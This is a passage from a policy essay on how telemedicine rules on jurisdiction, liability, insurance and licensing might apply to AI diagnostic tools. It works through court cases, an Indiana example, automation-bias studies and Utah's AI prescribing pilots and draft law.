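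Vermont's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2025 in the state's lawsuit against Meta over Instagram's effects on young people. The court held that a company that seeks out a state's market for its own gain "can expect to be haled into court in that jurisdiction" (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026). The US Supreme Court refused to hear Meta's appeal in May 2026 (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent but leaves the Vermont ruling in place.

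Eric Goldman, a law professor who tried to teach *Briskin*, calls the opinion "absolutely unteachable" in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* Among other things, he could not tell his students how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California. The developer of a diagnostic app can avoid it more easily, by checking where users are and refusing to serve those in California. A developer that knowingly serves users there has a weak objection to being sued in the state.

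*Briskin* binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states. It also concerned deliberate data collection, whereas most claims over a diagnosis allege a careless mistake, so a court elsewhere could limit it to privacy cases. Judge Callahan, who dissented, also worried about users who travel with their devices, much as earlier judges had worried about patients who travel with their prescriptions. The majority thought this irrelevant because Shopify knew where Briskin's phone was. That reasoning might not apply if a patient hid a trip from an app or switched off its access to the phone's location.

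*Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023) allows a cruder way to sue an out-of-state company, which requires no connection between the claim and the state. Robert Mallory, a Virginian, had worked for a Virginia-based railway in Virginia and Ohio and blamed chemicals at work for his colon cancer. He sued in Pennsylvania, where the railway had registered to do business. Pennsylvania treats registration as consent to be sued there over any claim, and SCOTUSblog reports that five of the nine justices upheld this.

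A developer registered in Pennsylvania might therefore have to defend a lawsuit there over an Ohio scan. A physician does not give that consent just by obtaining a Pennsylvania licence. But few states treat registration as consent to such lawsuits, and companies that sell into a state entirely from outside it often don't have to register. Pennsylvania's law may also fail on other grounds. Justice Alito, whose vote was essential, suggested that it might burden interstate trade too heavily, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023).

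### The company behind the developer

Many developers build their tools on another company's general-purpose model. That company may never deal with a hospital or a patient, and a court in the patient's state may be unable to hear a claim against it. The best guide to whether it can is a recent series of cases about batteries.

Samsung SDI, a Korean company, makes a small cylindrical battery called the 18650. It supplies manufacturers, who use it in products such as power tools. People also buy single cells for e-cigarettes, and some of these have exploded in their pockets. Courts disagree about whether the injured can sue Samsung SDI at home:

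- **Texas.** In May 2025, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a suit because of Samsung's contracts with Black & Decker, HP and Dell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Burn Victim Gets Samsung Suit Reinstated by Fifth Circuit* (2025). The same judges withdrew that opinion in December and replaced it with the Fifth Circuit's *Ethridge v. Samsung SDI Co* (2025). This time they ruled unanimously for Samsung, as its lawyers report in Thompson Coe's *Houston Team Prevails in Fifth Circuit*.
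- **Indiana.** The Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, also ruled for Samsung. Bloomberg Law's *Samsung SDI Gets Exploding Battery Lawsuit Dismissal Affirmed* (2025) reports that it saw two separate streams of trade. Samsung had deliberately used one to reach Indiana, but the battery that exploded had come through the other.
- **Minnesota.** State courts let Shawn Peters sue. His lawyers, Coyle, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *Respondent’s Brief in Opposition*, stress that Samsung had shipped millions of these batteries directly into the state. A group supporting Samsung, in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Supreme Court to Fix Chaotic Personal Jurisdiction Rules* (2026), replies that it sold sealed packs to three carefully vetted manufacturers, and that somebody else broke one open.

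On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the Texas or Minnesota case (Mealey's, *High Court Denies 2 Petitions In Exploding Vape Cases Against Battery Makers*, 2026), so the disagreement continues.

A model supplier could have thousands of Ohio customers who use its model to write emails or computer code. A patient suing it there over a misread scan would have to show that the claim relates to that business. The Ninth Circuit has interpreted *Ford* to require contacts of a kind that tend to cause similar injuries, and selling an email assistant does not tend to cause missed tumours. The supplier's position would be stronger if its terms prohibited medical use, like that of a battery maker that sells only for use in sealed packs. It would be much weaker if the supplier marketed the model to Ohio hospitals.

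Shopify, however, was also a supplier that the customer never saw, and the court still allowed the suit against it. Its code ran on Briskin's phone and it handled his purchase as it happened, whereas Samsung had no further involvement with a battery after selling it. A model supplier that processes each scan on its own servers somewhat resembles Shopify, but the request usually comes from the developer's computers and may not show where the patient is. A supplier that publishes a model for anyone to download, and never learns who uses it, is closer to Samsung.

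The patient can still sue the supplier in the supplier's home state. The patient can also sue the developer in Ohio, and the developer can then seek to recover from the supplier. But some states let an intermediate seller out of the suit. According to the *Peters Petition Appendix* (2026), Minnesota law requires courts to dismiss a strict liability claim against a seller that did not make the product and correctly identifies the company that did. Two vape shops sought dismissal on this ground in the Peters case but failed because Peters had alleged that they knew the batteries were defective. If a seller of diagnostic software succeeded, the patient's strict liability claim could depend on being able to sue an out-of-state manufacturer.

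### Asking a developer for an agent and insurance

Neither Florida's terms for remote physicians (a local agent, insurance and an agreed place for lawsuits) nor Indiana's consent rule depends on the defendant being human. A company can appoint an agent and buy insurance more easily than most physicians can.

Registration terms work only if the state offers something in return. A remote physician accepts Florida's terms because treating Floridians without registering or holding a licence is illegal. If advisory AI needs no licence, as the consultant analogy suggests, its developer gains nothing by registering. A legislature would have to create the obligation, either by making these terms a condition of selling diagnostic tools in the state or by forbidding hospitals to use tools from developers that have not accepted them. Regulating hospitals has the advantage that the state already licenses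 them and they know which tools they have bought. Hospitals could also require the developer to name its model supplier and obtain the supplier's consent to suits in the state, which would prevent a later dispute over whether the supplier can be sued there.

The Cicero Institute has drafted terms of this kind for companies that need its proposed licence, a group that leaves out most advisory AI. Each company would:

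- name an official with authority to receive legal papers;
- carry insurance comparable to a human specialist's, with $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as the example;
- post a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that the insurance does not cover;
- buy tail cover lasting a year longer than the state's time limit for malpractice suits, so that patients have someone to claim from if the company closes.

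The tail cover is a particularly good idea for start-ups, many of which will not exist by the time a patient discovers a missed tumour. The insurance limits are less convincing, because they suit the number of patients one specialist sees. If a faulty update injured 12 patients and each won $500,000, a policy with a $3 million total limit would cover half of the $6 million owed, and the bond would add less than 1%. A state would also have to specify that the policy covers bodily injury caused by AI, since insurers now offer general liability policies that exclude it.

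A consent requirement should survive a constitutional challenge more easily if it covers only injuries from using the tool on patients in the state. Such a requirement would be much narrower than the Pennsylvania law in *Mallory* and closer to the certificate Indiana once required clinicians to sign. Federal device law is also unlikely to block these terms, because they don't affect how a tool works or what its label says, though nobody seems to have tested this.

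The terms are most useful in situation C, where no licensed, insured clinician is involved. An app that diagnoses patients directly is the closest match to the remote providers Florida already registers, so a legislature could copy much of Florida's statute. In situations A and B, the patient usually has an insured clinician to sue, so the terms would mainly help when the developer is at fault.

| Rule | A: local clinician | B: remote clinician | C: patient alone | Result |
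|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's state governs | Applies | Applies if someone checks the location | Applies if the app checks | Carries over, but caps may not protect the developer |
| Consultation exception | Fits if the clinician really reviews | Fits if the clinician may also treat or advise in that state | Does not fit | Carries over by analogy, for advisory AI only |
| Duty from foreseeable reliance | Disputed | Disputed | More likely | Depends on the state and the kind of mistake |
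| Suit in the patient's state | Developer: yes | Developer: probably, if it also sells there | Developer: probably, if it knows where users are | Often easier than against a physician; uncertain for model suppliers |
| Agent, consent and insurance | Needs a new law | Needs a new law | Needs a new law, but Florida's is a close model | Carries over only if legislatures act |

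## Where does the comparison with remote physicians fail?

Even if each rule carries over on its own, applying all of them to a single patient's case can give a different result. Indiana makes a good test because it has a rule for nearly every step. Suppose a patient arrives at an Indiana emergency department at night with a severe headache. The scan shows a small brain bleed, but nobody reports it and the patient goes home. The bleed grows and leaves the patient with permanent disabilities, and a jury values the losses at $3 million. In one version, a radiologist in Ohio misread the scan. In the other, a California developer's tool marked the scan clear and a physician at the hospital accepted the result.

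### The radiologist in Ohio

The Ohio radiologist reads scans for the hospital every night under a contract. Indiana's definition of medical practice, as published by FindLaw, includes diagnosing a person in Indiana electronically if the physician does so regularly or has agreed to. A Medical Licensing Board of Indiana rule in the *Indiana Administrative Code* requires a licence even if the physician never sees the patient. The radiologist therefore needs an Indiana licence, but an Ohio colleague who gave an Indiana physician a single second opinion would not.

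Courts generally find that a radiologist owes a duty to the patient whose scan they read. Indiana's courts could probably hear the case on two grounds. The first is the state's automatic consent rule, in Counsel Stack's *Ind. Code § 25-1-9.5-9* (2026), which applies to practitioners who establish a provider–patient relationship with someone in Indiana. A radiologist might argue that reading the scan of a patient they have never met doesn't establish one. The second ground is the minimum-contacts test, which working for an Indiana hospital every night should satisfy. Indiana law would probably also govern the claim, because the patient and the injury are both there.

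After a medical review panel has given its opinion, the state's cap reduces the $3 million to $1.8 million. If the radiologist has enrolled in Indiana's scheme, the radiologist's insurer pays $500,000 and the Patient's Compensation Fund pays $1.3 million. The patient can reach the fund without winning at trial. Writing for the Indiana Supreme Court, Chief Justice Rush (2024) explained that a patient can seek the excess from the fund once a provider has settled for the most it can owe. The cap costs this patient $1.2 million, but the insurer and the fund should both be able to pay their shares.

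### The developer in California

In the second version, the hospital physician has an Indiana licence and the tool does not. Indiana defines a licensee as an individual, so neither the software nor its developer could get a licence. The state's exceptions for outside advice also apply to people, covering a nonresident physician who gives a second opinion and, according to Counsel Stack, an out-of-state practitioner whom an Indiana licensee calls in. The tool's legal position therefore depends on the physician who adopts its answer. Indiana's medical board could discipline the Ohio radiologist for missing the bleed, but here it can discipline only the physician who relied on the software.

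That physician clearly owes the patient a duty. The developer also owes one if a court treats the software as a product, but otherwise the patient has to argue that the duty exists. Indiana's rule that out-of-state telehealth practitioners automatically consent to its courts' jurisdiction doesn't cover the developer. The Indiana Professional Licensing Agency's *Telehealth Certification for Out-of-State Practitioners* lists who may provide telehealth in the state, including athletic trainers and veterinarians but no software companies. The patient therefore has to establish jurisdiction over the developer through minimum contacts alone, though selling the tool to an Indiana hospital should be enough.

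The two paths differ most in malpractice protections. Indiana's Medical Malpractice Act applies to care by a "health care provider", as The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI* explains. Counsel Stack's *§ 34-18-2-14* (2026) gives the definition, which lists physicians, hospitals, nurses and others whom the state licenses or authorises to provide care, along with their officers, employees and agents. A software maker is not ordinarily any of these. It could claim to have acted as the hospital's agent, but that claim is weak if it sells the same product to hundreds of hospitals on its own terms. It could also argue that the Act's damages cap applies whoever pays, since it limits the "total amount recoverable for an injury". That argument is weak too, because the cap belongs to a statute about malpractice by providers.

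The claim against the developer therefore needs no review panel, has no cap on damages, and receives no money from the state fund. The patient has to pursue two cases on different timetables, because the claim against the physician normally waits for the panel while the claim against the developer can go straight to court. Despite the term "strict liability", Indiana's product liability statute also requires the patient to prove that the developer was careless if the claim is about design or warnings.

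Suppose the jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the physician, and each pays only its own share. The developer owes $1.8 million. The physician's share is $1.2 million, of which the insurer pays $500,000 and the fund $700,000. The patient recovers the full $3 million if the developer can pay its share, but only $2.2 million if the developer has $1 million of insurance and no other assets. If the jury had put all the fault on that same developer, the patient would collect only $1 million, less than the Ohio radiologist's patient would get.

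| Step | Ohio radiologist | California tool and local physician |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The radiologist needs one from Indiana | The physician has one; the tool cannot |
| Duty | Clear | Clear for the physician; for the developer, it may depend on whether software is a product |
| Court | Indiana, through contacts and probably consent | Indiana, but only through contacts for the developer |
| Law | Indiana malpractice law | Indiana malpractice law for the physician; product or negligence law for the developer |
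| Panel and cap | Both apply if the radiologist has enrolled | Both apply to the claim against an enrolled physician, but not to the claim against the developer |
| Payer | Insurer, then state fund | The same for the physician's share; the developer's insurance and assets for the rest |

### One mistake and 300 patients

A radiologist who misreads a scan usually injures one patient, but a developer that releases a faulty update can cause the same mistake in every hospital that installs it. Suppose an update adds one missed bleed per 10,000 scans, and hospitals run 3 million scans through it before anyone notices. If each of the 300 extra misses injures a patient, the update has caused 300 injuries.

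The average malpractice payment for a physician in 2025 was about $514,000, according to White's *Fewer Physicians Report Being Sued but Medical Malpractice Claim Severity Keeps Rising*, which uses data from the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal record of such payments. At that average, the 300 injuries would cost $154 million. A policy like a physician's, with a limit of $3 million a year, would pay less than 2% of this, or $10,000 per patient.

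These figures are rough. Radiology payments since 2010 have averaged $344,197, according to AuntMinnie, which would lower the total to $103 million. Many injured patients never sue, while some brain injuries cost far more than the average. But even $103 million is more than 30 times the policy limit.

If 200 radiologists instead read the same 3 million scans, 15,000 each, and missed the same 300 bleeds, each would face one or two claims, costing about $770,000 on average. If each had a policy that paid up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, the 200 policies together would provide up to $600 million a year to cover the same injuries.

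A single hospital could easily fail to notice the faulty update. A hospital that does 10,000 scans a year would have one extra miss, which would look like bad luck to its staff and to the patient's lawyer. The developer might see a pattern across all its customers, but only if they reported what eventually happened to their patients.

Insurers would also struggle to set premiums. White says that malpractice insurers often need three to five years to find out whether they charged enough in a given year. By then, a developer may have replaced its model several times, so the insurer would be using an old version's record to price the new one.

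Losses too big for one policy are usually pooled, and Indiana already has a pool. Its compensation fund is paid for by a surcharge on the insurance of physicians and hospitals, according to WKW's *Indiana’s Medical Malpractice Damage Cap*, a law firm's guide. A state could put a similar charge on diagnostic tools. If hospitals ran 3 million scans a year through a tool and a failure like this happened once in ten years, a charge of about $5 a scan would cover it. That is little compared with the price of a head scan, but it would add about 40% to the cost of the tool for a hospital that pays $120,000 a year for software and uses it on 10,000 scans, or $12 a scan.

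A state pool would also face a smaller loss than the developer would. Indiana has about 2% of the US population, so it might have six of the 300 injured patients, at a cost of roughly $3 million. The weak point of any such scheme is the assumption of one failure in ten years, because nobody has the data to say whether that rate is too high or too low. An insurer or fund that set it too low could run out of money.

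### Several companies behind one answer

The Ohio radiologist's patient knows whose judgement failed, but in the California case several parties may share the fault. The supplier may have updated its general-purpose model in March, the developer may have tested the new version only on old scans, and the hospital may have chosen a setting that flags fewer bleeds. Each could truthfully blame the others. The patient would need all of their internal records, and an expert to read them, before asking a jury to divide the fault. An Indiana court may also lack jurisdiction over the supplier.

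Enterprise liability would spare the patient most of this, because one organisation would answer to the patient for everything that went wrong and then recover what it could from the others. The Indiana Professional Licensing Agency's *Out of State Telehealth Practitioners Employer or Contractor Certification Form* was a small step in this direction. It stopped companies that employ or contract with remote clinicians from disputing where a patient could sue, but it did not make them liable for the clinicians' mistakes.

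For advisory AI, the hospital is the best candidate to bear liability. It chose the tool, it is local and licensed, and it can take part in the state's compensation scheme. Making hospitals liable would also deal with much of the insurance problem. If the 3 million scans came from 300 hospitals, each would face about one claim, which its own policy could probably cover.

Making hospitals pay for a developer's mistakes creates three problems. First, the developer has less reason to be careful unless hospitals can recover the money from it, and vendors' contracts often limit that recovery. Second, several of the hospitals may have the same insurer, which would then face many of the 300 claims at once. Third, when a patient uses an app alone, no hospital is involved, so the company offering the app would have to be liable.

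### Nobody to suspend

A medical board can end a physician's career, and the physician cannot easily escape this by moving to another state. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank partly to stop incompetent practitioners from moving between states without anyone learning of their past. Hospitals and licensing boards can consult it, according to the Data Bank's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026).

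The Data Bank defines a practitioner as an individual. If the Indiana physician's insurer settles, the payment goes on that physician's record. If the developer pays for its own share of the same injury, there is no practitioner to report. A hospital can therefore learn about the missed bleed from the Data Bank when it considers hiring the physician, but not when it considers buying the tool.

It is also unclear what a state would suspend if an AI tool were at fault. By the time a board investigated, the developer might have replaced the faulty version. Banning the old version would then punish nobody, and banning the company could take away a tool that now works well. An Ohio radiologist who gave up a licence after a complaint could not return under a new name, but an AI company could dissolve and its founders could start another one with the same model and no record of complaints.

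Software has some advantages here, however. A developer can correct a fault in every hospital on the same day, whereas disciplining a radiologist improves at most one person's work. Software's mistakes can also be easier to examine. According to research described by AuntMinnie, radiology payments may be high partly because scans leave a lasting record for experts to review. A log could add which version of the tool ran, its setting, what it found, and how long the physician looked before accepting the result.

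If the developer has kept the version of the AI tool that read a scan, an expert can rerun it on the same scan, which is impossible with a radiologist's original judgement. But a developer that expects lawsuits has little reason to keep such evidence voluntarily, so a state would have to require it. ProAssurance's *Medical Professional Liability State Profile* gives Indiana's time limit for malpractice suits as two years, which is a sensible minimum for keeping each version after its last use. If someone collected the tool's logs in one place, medical boards and hospitals would have something similar to the National Practitioner Data Bank's record of a physician.

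### Can the local physician judge the advice?

The consultation exception relies on the local physician to recognise bad advice. Recent evidence suggests that physicians often fail to do this when the advice comes from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, were given six written cases to diagnose and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

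NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which researchers planted serious medical errors in the ChatGPT advice offered to one group of physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The physicians had taken a course and were free to ignore the software, so the result is worrying even though the trial was small and used invented patients. Current models are better than GPT-4o and should make fewer mistakes, which helps patients but also gives physicians less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

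Having the software explain its output may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an older study in which a deliberately biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also gave explanations, their accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

A different problem arises when the AI is better at diagnosis than the person checking it. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it presents in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

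| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. If the AI's mistakes on the hard cases were independent of the physicians', the AI would be right and the physician wrong in about 53% of those cases, and the reverse would happen in about 6%. When only one of them was right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten, so a reviewing physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would make the diagnoses much worse.

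The study doesn't show that physician review is useless in a hospital. The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice many would have referred such patients to a specialist or a team. The cases also tested diagnosis as a whole, not just a narrow task like finding a small bleed on a scan. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the patients independently.

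But another *Science* paper reported a similar result. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases, according to epocrates' summary, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) considers whether doctors will eventually make AI's decisions worse by intervening.

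One can reply that local physicians often cannot judge a human specialist's advice either, which is why they ask for it. Under malpractice law, a formal consultant therefore owes a duty directly to the patient. A developer whose tool outperforms the physicians who check it is in a similar position. The physicians' limited ability to check the tool is thus a good reason to hold the developer to its own duty, using telemedicine law as the model.

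The reply does not justify applying the licensing exception to the tool, because the exception excuses outside advice on the grounds that a local physician makes the decision. A log can record that the Indiana physician spent 40 seconds on the scan, but not whether the physician was capable of finding the bleed. Review is most useful when the physician has information the tool lacks, such as that the scan belongs to another patient or that the patient hit their head that afternoon. A hospital could ask the physician to check for such information instead of repeating the tool's work.

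### One tool under several states' rules

A remote physician has to apply for permission to practice in each patient's state or find an exception, and so has some reason to learn that state's rules. A developer can sell an AI diagnostic tool in all fifty states, and most of the duties that states attach to the tool fall on the clinicians and clinics that use it rather than on the developer.

A single AI assistant can read a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and draft a message to the patient about it. Texas regulates the clinician's use of AI for diagnosis, while California regulates the message. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes new rules for mental health care in Maine and Arizona.

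| State and provision | What the user must do | Effect of a clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| California, Health and Safety Code section 1339.75 | Tell the patient that generative AI wrote a message about clinical information, and how to reach a person | No notice needed if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message |
| Texas, Health and Safety Code section 183.005 | Review the records that AI creates, and tell patients about the use of AI for diagnosis | Review is compulsory and does not replace the notice |
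| Maine, HB 2082, for mental health professionals | Keep AI to administrative and limited supplementary work | Treatment decisions by AI remain forbidden |
| Arizona, behavioural health regulations from January 2027 | Obtain and document the patient's informed consent before using AI in a service | No exception reported |

A physician in California who carefully reviews an AI-written draft can send it without mentioning AI, but a physician in Texas must tell the patient even after the same review. A therapist in Maine may use an AI assistant to schedule appointments but not to choose treatment.

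The brain-scan tool is less regulated. If it only marks images, the Texas statute applies but the California one does not. Indiana's 2026 law on AI in healthcare, HB 1271, is mostly about payment and requires a provider or billing professional to review payment claims that AI has prepared. For the scan itself, the Indiana patient has to rely on the ordinary standard of care.

Geographic settings can handle most of these differences. The assistant could add the Texas notice automatically, wait for a record of consent in Arizona, and switch off treatment suggestions for therapists in Maine. Software is arguably more reliable than a busy physician at applying such rules. Alternatively, the developer could build in review, notice and consent everywhere, which should satisfy California, Texas and Arizona, but the developer would still have to switch off treatment suggestions for therapists in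 Maine.

To apply the right rule, a tool's settings must account for where the patient is and what kind of professional is using the tool. If a California physician treats a patient in Texas by video, a setting based on the clinic's address would apply the wrong state's rule. Somebody also has to update the settings, and the developer and the clinic may each assume that the other is doing it.

Breaking one of these rules could lead to a fine or a licensing board complaint, but it would seldom decide an injury claim. A patient in Texas whose physician never mentioned the AI would still have to prove that the omission caused the harm, perhaps by showing that they would have asked for a second reading and that a second radiologist would have found the bleed.

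## Can a state license an AI system as it licenses a remote physician?

When a clinician reviews every output, a state can regulate a diagnostic tool by regulating the clinician. That doesn't work for autonomous AI, which diagnoses or prescribes before anyone with a license has looked at the case. A Colorado physician who treated patients in Utah would need Utah's permission, but software can't get an ordinary medical license, so a state that wants to allow autonomous AI has to create another kind of permission.

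Utah has authorised AI systems through temporary agreements with a few companies. The Cicero Institute wants states to go further and license the companies. Pennsylvania, by contrast, has sued a company, alleging that its chatbot practised medicine without a licence.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic runs a website where people describe their symptoms to an AI and can then pay $39 for a video visit with a physician. In January 2026 it also began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls this the first pilot of its kind in the country. The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

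The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take and whether they have had the blood tests they need. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. A physician takes over if they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for one. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm's article.

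Physicians check the software's work in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check a random sample, which Dinsmore puts at about 10%. Under the original plan, the first phase would end after 250 patients. The state now requires 250 reviewed renewals for each group of drugs, and the office's approval, before that group can leave the first phase.

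Even if physicians found no serious errors in the 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80, by the usual statistical standard. Another 1,000 renewals without a serious error in the second phase would lower that upper limit to about 1 in 400. At that rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions would make about 240 serious errors. The real rate may be far lower, but the pilot needs many more cases to show it.

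About three months after the launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated its software's disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients. These results all come from the first phase, when a physician approved each renewal, so they show how the software performs as advisory AI but are much weaker evidence of how safe it would be on its own.

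### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah calls its contract a regulatory mitigation agreement. The AI office and the agency that regulates the activity both sign it. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice over the renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. The first term lasts up to 12 months. Doctronic's expired in October 2026, but on 1 December Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running, so the office has presumably extended it.

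The agreement also relaxes some rules for telehealth providers. For instance, Doctronic's AI doesn't have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, though the company promised to log every decision. An injured patient would need that log to see the software's questions and how it interpreted the answers.

Patients keep all their legal remedies. The Utah Office of AI Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its agreements do not license AI companies or shield them from liability, and that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription. The physician's role offers limited reassurance, because the Division also promised not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal, if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

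A patient could still sue that physician, but might have trouble showing that the physician owed them a duty. Radiologists owe a duty to patients they never meet because they read those patients' scans, but in the later phases the named prescriber may have read nothing about the patient before the prescription reached the pharmacy. The prescriber's signature is evidence of a relationship, and a court might well find it sufficient, but the agreement does not settle that question or whether the company itself owes the duty of a healthcare provider.

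The Utah Office of AI Policy says companies must carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient, but it does not give a minimum amount. Doctronic's signed agreement requires adequate "financial resources" but does not mention insurance, although the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* has applicants submit their policies for review before they sign. A self-insured company pays claims out of its own money, so a patient with a large claim against a start-up is much worse off than under Florida's rules, which require remote physicians to show a minimum level of cover.

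Utah's promise also doesn't bind other states. It covers renewals for Utah residents through pharmacists licensed in Utah, whereas licensing law usually depends on where the patient is. Doctronic's list of drugs includes fluoxetine, which Christian Hageseth prescribed from Colorado to a student in California. If a Utah resident renewed it while staying in California, California could treat the renewal as unlicensed practice. The agreement wouldn't cover a Californian visiting Utah, even though Utah's licensing law would usually apply.

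Federal law also applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether software like this is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Utah cannot waive any federal requirement on either point.

### An AI that prescribes for new patients

Renewing a prescription relies on an earlier physician's diagnosis. In Nolla Health's pilot, the AI assesses the patient's acne and chooses the first treatment, so its role is closer to that of a remote physician seeing a new patient. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot, which will end on 5 October 2027.

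Adults in Utah send photos of their faces and answer questions in an app. The AI can choose only from approved combinations of creams and gels, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

Accounts of the supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. The AI then prescribes by itself for 500 patients, with daily reviews afterwards, and finally physicians review a sample each week. The state describes supervision that is stricter at the start and looser later. Two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly checks of at least 10% in the third. To reach the second stage, the AI must agree with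 the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that should have stopped it.

A 95% agreement rate would be alarming for a cancer scan but is easier to accept for acne, because physicians may reasonably prefer different creams and most mistakes would cause irritation or a delay in finding a better treatment. If a patient has a severe reaction, the pilot requires the company to report it to the state within 24 hours and immediately go back to having physicians approve everything. Medical boards can also suspend a dangerous physician in an emergency, but one software change can restore human review for every patient at once.

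Utah has also approved pilots in which August AI and Legion Health would renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness would design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology reported in October 2026 that the August AI and Expect Fitness pilots had not started.

### The medical board objects

Utah's medical board learned about the Doctronic pilot after it was available to patients. Doctronic had signed its agreement more than two months before the launch and had promised to share its results with the board.

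In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board argued that every refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without those checks, patients could stay on the wrong drug for months or years.

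The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The officials reminded the board members that their role is advisory and suggested that they should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

The physician's approval is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the board's larger objection to letting software decide at all. The state would have to answer that objection before the second phase.

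Doctronic had argued in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, an AI that asks detailed questions every time might be more careful than current practice, though neither side cited a direct comparison. Doctronic did cite a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which was not about renewals.

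Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in a letter to the AI office, adding that renewals often depend on overdue laboratory tests or changes in a patient's condition. Doctronic's AI already asks about most of these. The dispute is whether it can recognise a worrying answer, particularly when the patient doesn't.

The board has since gained some influence. At its June meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), members discussed forming a group to review proposals with the AI office. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this". The board now has an AI working group that sees proposals before the state approves them. Utah has also removed two drugs that were on Doctronic's list when the state first signed it. One was flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself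 cause dangerous rhythms. The removals give some support to the board's complaint about the first review.

### Utah's draft law

On 24 November 2026, the AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published draft legislation for the 2027 session. The office describes it as "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's account of the draft lists three classes of clinical AI:

- **Assistive** systems suggest a diagnosis or draft a note, and take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to.
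- **Directive** systems act before a provider reviews the case, but follow an approved written protocol.
- **Integrated autonomous** systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

The first class is advisory AI, and the other two are both autonomous in the sense that matters to a patient. A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. The draft excludes five common substitutes: checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete, letting an output proceed unless someone stops it, and giving the reviewer too many outputs or too little time or information.

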